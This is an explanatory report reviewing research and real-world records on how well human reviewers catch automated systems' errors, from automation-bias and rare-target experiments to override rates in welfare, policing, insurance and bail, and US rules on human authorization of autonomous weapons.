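In March 2024, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. The following January, EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasized that they followed fair and unfair systems equally. Both summaries are accurate. The reviewers rejected the AI's clear favorite about 45% of the time, which makes them look independent, but they didn't single out the discriminatory recommendations, so the bias still affected their decisions.

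Gaudeul and colleagues describe the problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. That fits the low compliance, but the incentives make the fairness result harder to interpret. The generic AI was somewhat more accurate than the fair one at predicting how applicants would perform, so a professional who refused its advice on principle could expect to lose money. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. These incentives are arguably realistic, since real lenders and employers have similar ones, but they mean that the professionals may have noticed the discrimination and gone along with it anyway.

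### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from what they believed to be an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

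People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds where they could. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, where beginners overestimate their own competence.

Switching answers is a poor measure of automation bias, though, because a sensible person should change a wrong answer after good advice. Participants also got only 2.65 of 5 practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing does no worse by taking advice, so the experiment is better evidence about who listens to an AI than about whether competent reviewers catch its errors.

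In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, though these figures include rounds in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

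The two groups reportedly rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of these rounds. This result is doubtful because the comparison seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and had AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520, and the comparison covers 516. A cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and changed nothing would count as averse to algorithms. The same problem would make the rates of switching to wrong advice too low in both groups, since nobody can switch to an answer they have already given.

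### When dangers are rare

In the experiments so far, the machine was often wrong. A deployed system might produce only one harmful proposal in a thousand, and two older lines of research suggest that people will be worse at catching errors that rare.

In 1948 Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed a larger share of the jumps after the first half hour. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, such experiments use fleeting signals, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Declining attention is therefore a bigger worry for overrides than for approval gates, where the request waits.

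People miss rare things even when they can study an image for as long as they like. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search artificial luggage images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that the effect is very robust and that it also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers.

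Making an AI safer can still reduce the number of harmful requests that get through, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose reviewers miss harmful requests at the rates in the luggage experiment. If an agent makes 10,000 requests and 10% are harmful, reviewers catch 84% of the harmful ones and miss 160. If only 1% are harmful, they catch 70% and miss 30. But a catch rate measured while errors are common may not hold once they are rare.

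Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that specialists doing their real jobs missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a 14-radiologist practice, which raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed were found by all six.

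The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation probably can't explain the gap, since radiologists should try harder for patients they believe are real. Radiologists also raised somewhat more false alarms in the laboratory, 27% against 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers call more things suspicious when they expect to find something, which may explain some of the improvement.

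Dangerous items can make up far less than 1% of what a person checks. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of trials from a game in which players screened luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognizing the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap. Reviewers of AI outputs have the same disadvantage, because the worst failures may be of a kind they have never seen.

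The usual explanation for why people miss rare targets is that they give up searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there". Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that much of the problem is boredom, which lets people's minds wander. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, and after a quarter of the displays the researchers asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, the target's rarity added little to the explanation of misses once mind wandering was taken into account. The researchers do not claim that rarity has no effect of its own, which seems right, since they relied on self-reports and did not control who daydreamed.

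When no target was present, people in the experiment whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to answer. A long review can therefore mean that the reviewer was distracted, which is a problem for laws that use time as evidence of a proper review.

### Making people think before they approve

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Horowitz and Kahn's participants and the cadets all did this, which may help explain why they resisted wrong advice so much better than Dratsch's radiologists. But the tasks and people were too different for a fair comparison, and neither aircraft experiment had a group that saw the advice first.

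In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs with 199 participants. Each was meant to make people think before accepting an AI's answer: one had participants decide first and then allowed them to revise, one showed the answer only on request, and one showed it after a delay. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when they saw the answer and an explanation immediately, though the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction could easily pick the least safe one.

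Requiring reviewers to judge a case before seeing the software's output also takes time. A caseworker who needs twenty minutes to assess a file independently still needs twenty minutes when software has already scored it. That time is reasonable for a decision to take away someone's benefits, but it removes most of the labor saving that justified buying the software. An organization could limit the requirement to severe decisions or to a random sample of cases.

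Slowing people down helps less with catching rare dangers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving searches for rare targets, including forcing slower responses and having people search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers got feedback, and it also increased false alarms. So a compulsory ten-second pause before "approve" might make a reviewer less inclined to copy the AI, but there is little reason to expect it to help much in catching a bad request that appears once in a thousand.

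### Explanations and training

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one, even though they saw how each of an applicant's characteristics affected the grade. In the example that Gaudeul and colleagues give, the screen put two plus signs next to "Male" and two minus signs next to "Female". The result is discouraging for the idea that reviewers will find a machine's flaws if they know why it reached its answer.

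Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs push people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Some explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation helps if it gives the reviewer something to check, such as the document a figure came from, but one that only gives reasons may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

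The evidence for training is more promising but weaker. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on technology and decision-making may account for the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and they answered in 2025, when everyone had seen more of AI than the public had when it answered in 2022. The cadets were also more sensitive to how the AI was described. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the advice was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the cadets were trusting a label, which an optimistic vendor could exploit.

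In Horowitz and Kahn's curve, reliance on AI appears highest among people with a moderate background, so a short course could make a skeptical official more trusting without making them better at finding errors. This is a guess, because the experiment compared different people and nobody in it took a course. Training in the underlying job has better support, because the more experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better in both the mammogram and the aneurysm experiments.

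### Planting test cases

Airports plant fake weapons in X-ray images, and some retrain screeners whose monthly scores fall too low. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked whether planted cases also make people better at finding real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched for rare letters. They found 68.0% of them normally and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in planted letters and showed the student where each one was. False alarms did not rise significantly.

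To get this improvement, the researchers planted one case for every three real ones and gave three seconds of feedback on each planted case. Judging from the response times, this made the session roughly a third longer. An organization might do better to use the extra time for a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted cases was no better at detecting cancers than double screening, although double screening needs two people for every image.

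The benefit was also narrow. In another of Becker's experiments, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets steer people's eyes toward things that look like them. This implies that planting obvious file deletions among an AI agent's requests would do little to help a reviewer notice a subtle leak of customer data, so whoever writes the test cases has to guess how the system will fail.

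Becker and colleagues concluded that planted cases work by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback alone does not explain the benefit. An organization therefore has to choose whether to use planted cases to improve its reviewers' performance or to measure it. Planting many cases may improve performance, but the scores will come from reviewers who expect problems. Planting very few, as Evans and colleagues did, gives scores closer to ordinary performance.

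Rewards may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. When reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. Employers could cheaply try paying a bonus for catching a planted case.

### From the laboratory to the job

Most of these experiments had low stakes. The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade, and the human resources professionals earned about six euros. People might take more care if the dismissal or the missile were real. But care may not be enough, since the radiologists who were shown planted mammograms thought they were looking at real patients and still missed 30% of the cancers. Real jobs also add pressures that are absent in a laboratory, such as a backlog of cases or a manager who dislikes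 delays.

The sessions were also short. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, and the professionals made 12 choices without learning how any of them turned out. Several of those interviewed complained about the lack of feedback, with good reason, because a reviewer who never sees outcomes can't learn where a system tends to go wrong. Months of working with the same software might teach reviewers its weak spots or remove their initial suspicion. Sessions this short also can't show whether reviewers lose skill after years of leaving the work to a machine.

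The most serious limitation is that the experimenters chose how often the machine was wrong. Dratsch's AI was wrong on 12 of 40 images, and the aircraft advice was wrong about half the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This finding and the research on rare targets together suggest that reviewers of a good system will catch a smaller share of its errors than these experiments imply.

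These machines also didn't give fluent written arguments for their answers, as a language model can. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. Searching a picture also differs from reading a command that an AI agent proposes to run. An experiment with 1,053 testers comes closer to that task.

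An organization can avoid many of these problems by repeating Evans and colleagues' experiment on its own staff and system. They gave the planted patients fictitious names and kept the results out of official records. They did not tell a radiologist that a case was planted unless the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. They describe the process as challenging to set up but suggest it could become a routine quality check.

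## Records of how often reviewers overrule the machine

Organizations rarely publish tests that plant known errors among cases to see how many their own reviewers catch. Instead, journalists, campaigners and lawyers have uncovered how often reviewers change the machine's output, or how long they spend on it. The known override rates are very low, and doctors at one American insurer reportedly took about a second per claim. These figures come from real decisions about people, but without planted errors they don't show what share of mistakes reviewers catch. A few researchers have found other ways to tell good overrides from bad ones.

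### Poland's job seekers

Poland used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three profiles after an interview with employment office staff. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) explains that the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8 and used the total to pick the profile. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, 2% of job seekers were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile III could apply for very little help.

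No profile took effect until a staff member approved it, so this was an approval gate. Tarkowski reports in *Poland* that, according to official data, staff changed the software's choice in less than 1% of cases. Tarkowski does not say what period the figure covers, but the system had been running for more than four years at the time of writing.

Staff left the profiles alone even though 44% of them called the software useless in their everyday work in an official evaluation, GISWatch reports. The rules made it difficult to change a person's category, according to HIIG, and the EDPS found that some managers discouraged changes. *How context matters* (2025), a study of frontline staff in welfare offices, notes that earlier research had concentrated on reviewers' cognitive limits. In Poland, policy, the organization, professional norms and the technology itself also affected how staff oversaw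 the algorithm.

The official figure may also miss some human influence. Staff entered the interview answers, and a question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. An official who wanted somebody in profile II could presumably get that result by choosing a different answer, and the data would show no override. GISWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted the profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations. That could help someone who needed training but could also make the profile less accurate.

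The labor ministry initially shared only general information about the algorithm. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the questionnaire and the scoring method through a freedom of information request in 2016. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, though not because of the weak human check, and the government dropped it the following year. Tarkowski notes that the human rights commissioner who brought the case had objected to the lack of redress and to the legal basis for collecting the data.

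### Police officers and prison staff in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports domestic violence, police officers answer questions in VioGén, and the software produces a risk level that determines the protection she gets. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers follow the software in 95% of cases and attributes the figure to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that began in 2021, gives the same percentage. Spain introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, in 2025, so the 2014 rate may no longer describe what officers do.

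The remaining 5% were increases. An account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, adds that officers raised the assessed risk less often when they felt overworked. Officers' workload does not reduce the danger a woman faces, so this suggests that some officers skipped increases they would otherwise have made, although the audit's sample was not representative.

In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low risk. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the police accepted the score and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The article also credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall. Her death does not prove that the officer should have overruled the score, since some people in any low-risk group will still come to harm. Judging that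 decision would require knowing what the officer had learned from her that the questionnaire left out.

Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch that the system is a simple algorithm that gives more weight to factors that research has linked to repeat offending, but he declined to disclose the formula. Eticas says that it repeatedly offered the Spanish ministry a free, confidential internal audit from 2018 onward, and that the ministry welcomed the idea but did not act on it.

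Catalonia's prisons use another tool, RisCanvi, to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Prison professionals make the final assessment, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that they seem to agree with the algorithm in the great majority of cases. Eticas cites an official study of 410 prisoners on temporary release in 2010. Of those RisCanvi had rated a medium or high risk for violence, 42.7% did not reoffend. A correct forecast of medium risk implies that many such people won't reoffend, so these cases aren't necessarily errors. The study also covered only people the authorities had chosen to release.

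Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, is more positive. He found it about as accurate as human experts, more lenient, and well regarded by prison officials. If that is right, frequent agreement with the tool is less worrying, and staff who overruled it more often might keep more people in prison.

### Cigna's doctors

Many US states require a doctor at a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February.

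Cigna's process is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for a test. If it isn't, the claim goes to a doctor, who signs the denial. Former employees said doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former employee told ProPublica.

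Cost explains why nobody was reading the files. Former executives said that processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many cheap claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Cigna added the test, which made financial sense only if the doctor's veto took almost no time, because a full review of each claim would have cost more than it saved.

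Appeals were not much of a safeguard either, as Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. One patient who did appeal waited seven months after a $350 blood test before an outside reviewer found it justified. ProPublica reported that Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna, pointed to a separate process, prior authorization, in which about 80% of denials were overturned. Prior authorization covers requests made before treatment, so the figure is weak evidence of how many PxDx denials were wrong.

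Cigna disputes much of this. In a July statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", used for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures after patients had received them. It said the software automatically paid the vast majority of claims it checked, PxDx denials made up less than 1% of all claims, and most patients owed nothing extra. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

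Cigna did not give a different time in that filing. Its description doesn't clearly contradict the former employees, because a doctor can look at two codes and a policy without opening the patient's file. But software has already compared the codes, so a doctor who looks only at them is unlikely to find a reason to disagree, whether or not the software counts as AI.

A lawsuit by patients against Cigna has partly survived a motion to dismiss. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dealt with insurance plans that promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process complied because doctors were using the software. The judge held that a plan with those words does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the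 button". The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling is not a finding that Cigna's doctors behaved that way.

The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. They can therefore challenge the missing review without proving that a real review would have helped them. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026. Under the proposed timetable, the two sides will argue until March 2027 over whether the case can cover other patients. If the case reaches trial, the documents may show how long the doctors took.

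A similar suit concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that UnitedHealth's staff used when deciding how long to pay for older patients' rehabilitation. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that the case has survived a major challenge and that the company has had to hand over internal information. Social media posts in 2026 gave the algorithm a "90% error rate". In the complaint, that number is the share of denials reversed on appeal, and only about 0.2% of patients are said to appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for the other 99.8% could be very different. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted, which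 would make a low override rate a management target.

### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

A low override rate can result from careful checking or from no checking. In Poland, it could also have resulted from staff fearing their managers, or from staff changing the interview answers to get the result they wanted. The high approval rates for AI agents' actions are ambiguous in the same way.

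The override rate is easier to interpret when we know how often the machine is wrong. If VioGén underestimates the danger in 4% of cases, officers who raise 5% of the scores could be catching every such error. If it underestimates the danger in 20% of cases, they are catching at most a quarter.

Waiting for outcomes does not fully solve this, because the decision often affects what happens next. A woman whom the police protect may escape an attack that the software correctly predicted. A prisoner who stays locked up cannot show that he would have behaved well outside. A patient who gives up on a $350 bill leaves no evidence about whether the insurer should have paid it. To judge overrides, researchers need to know what would have happened if the reviewer had decided differently, or find another way to identify the machine's mistakes.

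### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault allowed researchers to identify some of the machine's mistakes. When somebody calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016, the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. If the score is above a certain level, the county investigates by default, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

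For a time, the system miscalculated some of the data behind the score, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores, so they could compare families with the same displayed score but different correct ones. If workers had followed only the displayed score, the correct score would have made no difference to their decisions, because they hadn't seen it.

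Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's errors in a real job.

The workers had unusually good conditions for catching errors, though. They heard the allegations themselves and could look up the family's history, so they could learn what the faulty data had left out. They had also done the same work without a score until recently. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, reportedly had no patient records to compare with the software's answer. The study also treats the corrected score as the right answer, so it can't show whether workers noticed errors that the algorithm would have made even with perfect data.

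A later study of the same hotline examined another kind of error, racial disparity. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022), compared four years of workers' decisions with what the algorithm alone would have done. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated was 9% with the workers and would have been 20% under the algorithm alone. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. The result contrasts with the European hiring and lending experiment, where human overseers did not screen out the machine's bias, although a smaller gap does not prove that each changed decision was better for the child.

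### Judges who overruled a bail algorithm

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better.

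Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The economists got around this by using the fact that similar defendants came before stricter and more lenient judges, more or less by chance. Suppose that judges who release 80% of defendants see 20% of those released miss court or commit another offense, and that judges who release 90% see 22%. Extending that trend suggests a rate of about 24% if judges released everyone. From estimates like these, the economists worked out how the algorithm would have performed if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge. Matching the shares is necessary because a judge can always reduce misconduct by jailing more people.

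The method relies on that extrapolation and on the near-random assignment of cases. It also counts only misconduct, though a judge may care about other things. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, 2024) found that Virginia judges regularly gave young defendants lighter sentences than their risk scores suggested. Young people reoffend more, but courts have long considered them less blameworthy. A study that scores judges only on predicting crime would count some of this deliberate leniency as error.

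Still, mercy can't easily explain most of Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's result. The judges who beat the algorithm seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked, and to overreact less to dramatic events. So an override is more likely to be worthwhile when the reviewer has relevant information that the machine lacks, which also fits the child welfare study. A court could try to identify its best judges from their records and let only them overrule the algorithm, but it would need many past cases for each judge, and removing the others' discretion would raise legal problems.

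In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analyzed a randomized trial in which judges saw a bail algorithm's recommendations in some cases and not in others. The recommendations didn't make the judges' decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judges, whether or not they saw its recommendations. Angelova's 90% comes from one algorithm and one group of judges, so reviewers who use a different system may not be equally bad.

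### Who took the blame in Tempe

When a human check fails and someone dies, blame can become a criminal matter. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone.

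The NTSB also faulted Uber. The company had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, which could conflict with Uber's own system. Managers could have checked recordings of operators at work but rarely did, and the company had no adequate way to deal with operators who came to trust the car too much. The NTSB blamed these failures on an inadequate safety culture and also criticized Arizona's weak oversight of such tests.

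Only the operator, Vasquez, was held criminally responsible. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. The following year prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family.

Madeleine Clare Elish had described this pattern before the crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, first presented in 2016, she argues that people often blame an accident on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the human takes the blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and its maker. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air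 France Flight 447, where public accounts emphasized the operators' mistakes over the design of their systems.

Vasquez is an imperfect example because she did have control. She might well have saved Herzberg if she had been watching the road, so it is reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But Uber gave her a monotonous job that people are known to do badly, took away her colleague and rarely checked how she was doing. The company was in a much better position than Vasquez to predict that some operator would eventually stop paying attention, and prosecuting only the operator gives companies little reason to fix this.

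Civil courts can divide the blame between a driver and a manufacturer. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon after the driver reached for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. Damages on that scale would give a manufacturer a strong reason to check whether its drivers are watching the road.

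## Military rules and targeting records on human authorization of force

In June 2026 a Pentagon official defended Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomous weapons, by claiming that it has always kept a human operator "in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If "in the loop" means that a person approves each strike, the official was wrong, because the directive allows weapons that choose and attack targets on their own once someone has switched them on.

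People still seem to approve most strikes, but this has not prevented the worst controversies, which concern targets in Gaza and Iran that software helped find and officers reportedly approved. The American rules deal mainly with weapons that fire without human approval, so they do little to stop an officer from approving a bad target in seconds.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further input, though some let an operator watch and override them.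 All of these types of weapon can meet the standard.

Autonomous weapons can meet the requirement for human judgment because that judgment may come early. An officer who switches on a weapon for two hours in a particular stretch of sea, knowing what it will attack there, has arguably exercised judgment over every shot it fires. The weapon must stay within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from the operator.

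The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. This flexibility is reasonable, because a gun defending a warship and a drone searching for targets in a town need different rules. But it also makes it very hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a commander failed to meet the standard.

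The directive gives senior officials a veto over weapons rather than individual strikes. Three officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided those systems target objects rather than people. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

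Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update and ran the aircraft identification experiments, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Pentagon declined to comment on any particular weapon when DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether the officials have ever refused one. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

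Some weapons have a human approval step only because their users choose to keep it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defense company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. US forces would normally need senior approval under the directive to drop that step, but the drone wouldn't need a redesign, and a military losing a war would be tempted to drop it.

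### The revision ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year after that. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, although it could have issued one without publishing it. The 2023 text remains the best public guide to US policy.

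The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision might look like. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, but also to ensure their systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This describes an ability to override the system, but the memorandum does not require a person to approve an attack beforehand.

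The memorandum also takes a possible veto away from AI companies by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or block its use. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, argues that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do. Nguyen thinks Congress should decide that.

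A supplier that can refuse is one of the few checks outside the chain of command, although there are good reasons not to let it switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle.

In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that rushing the update to meet the deadline could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause them. He added that an ally might close its bases to American forces after such an incident. He asked about software that recommends targets as well as about weapons.

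The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 2027. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation they want, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

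### The Senate's defense bill and the HALO Act

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill on June 10. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly had pushed for that idea, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

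The draft is more specific than the directive about what this involves. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected its targets. The bill would also write the Pentagon's review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. Much of the testing would fall to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

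These are mostly overrides and paperwork, though the records could be valuable after a bad strike. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in June, and Liang called its path through Congress that summer uncertain. The House committee's version would leave more of the details to the Pentagon.

Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, formally the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would go further. Schiff introduced it on June 8, and the Senate referred it to the same committee. It would require a commander's "independent review and analysis" before a weapon attacks previously unauthorized targets or materially expands its set of targets or its area. This approval gate would apply only when the system is about to exceed limits already set.

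Under the act, if an unmanned weapon's link to its operators fails or weakens, the weapon may not select and attack anything that an authorized operator has not already selected. The original 2012 directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, but the 2023 version dropped it.

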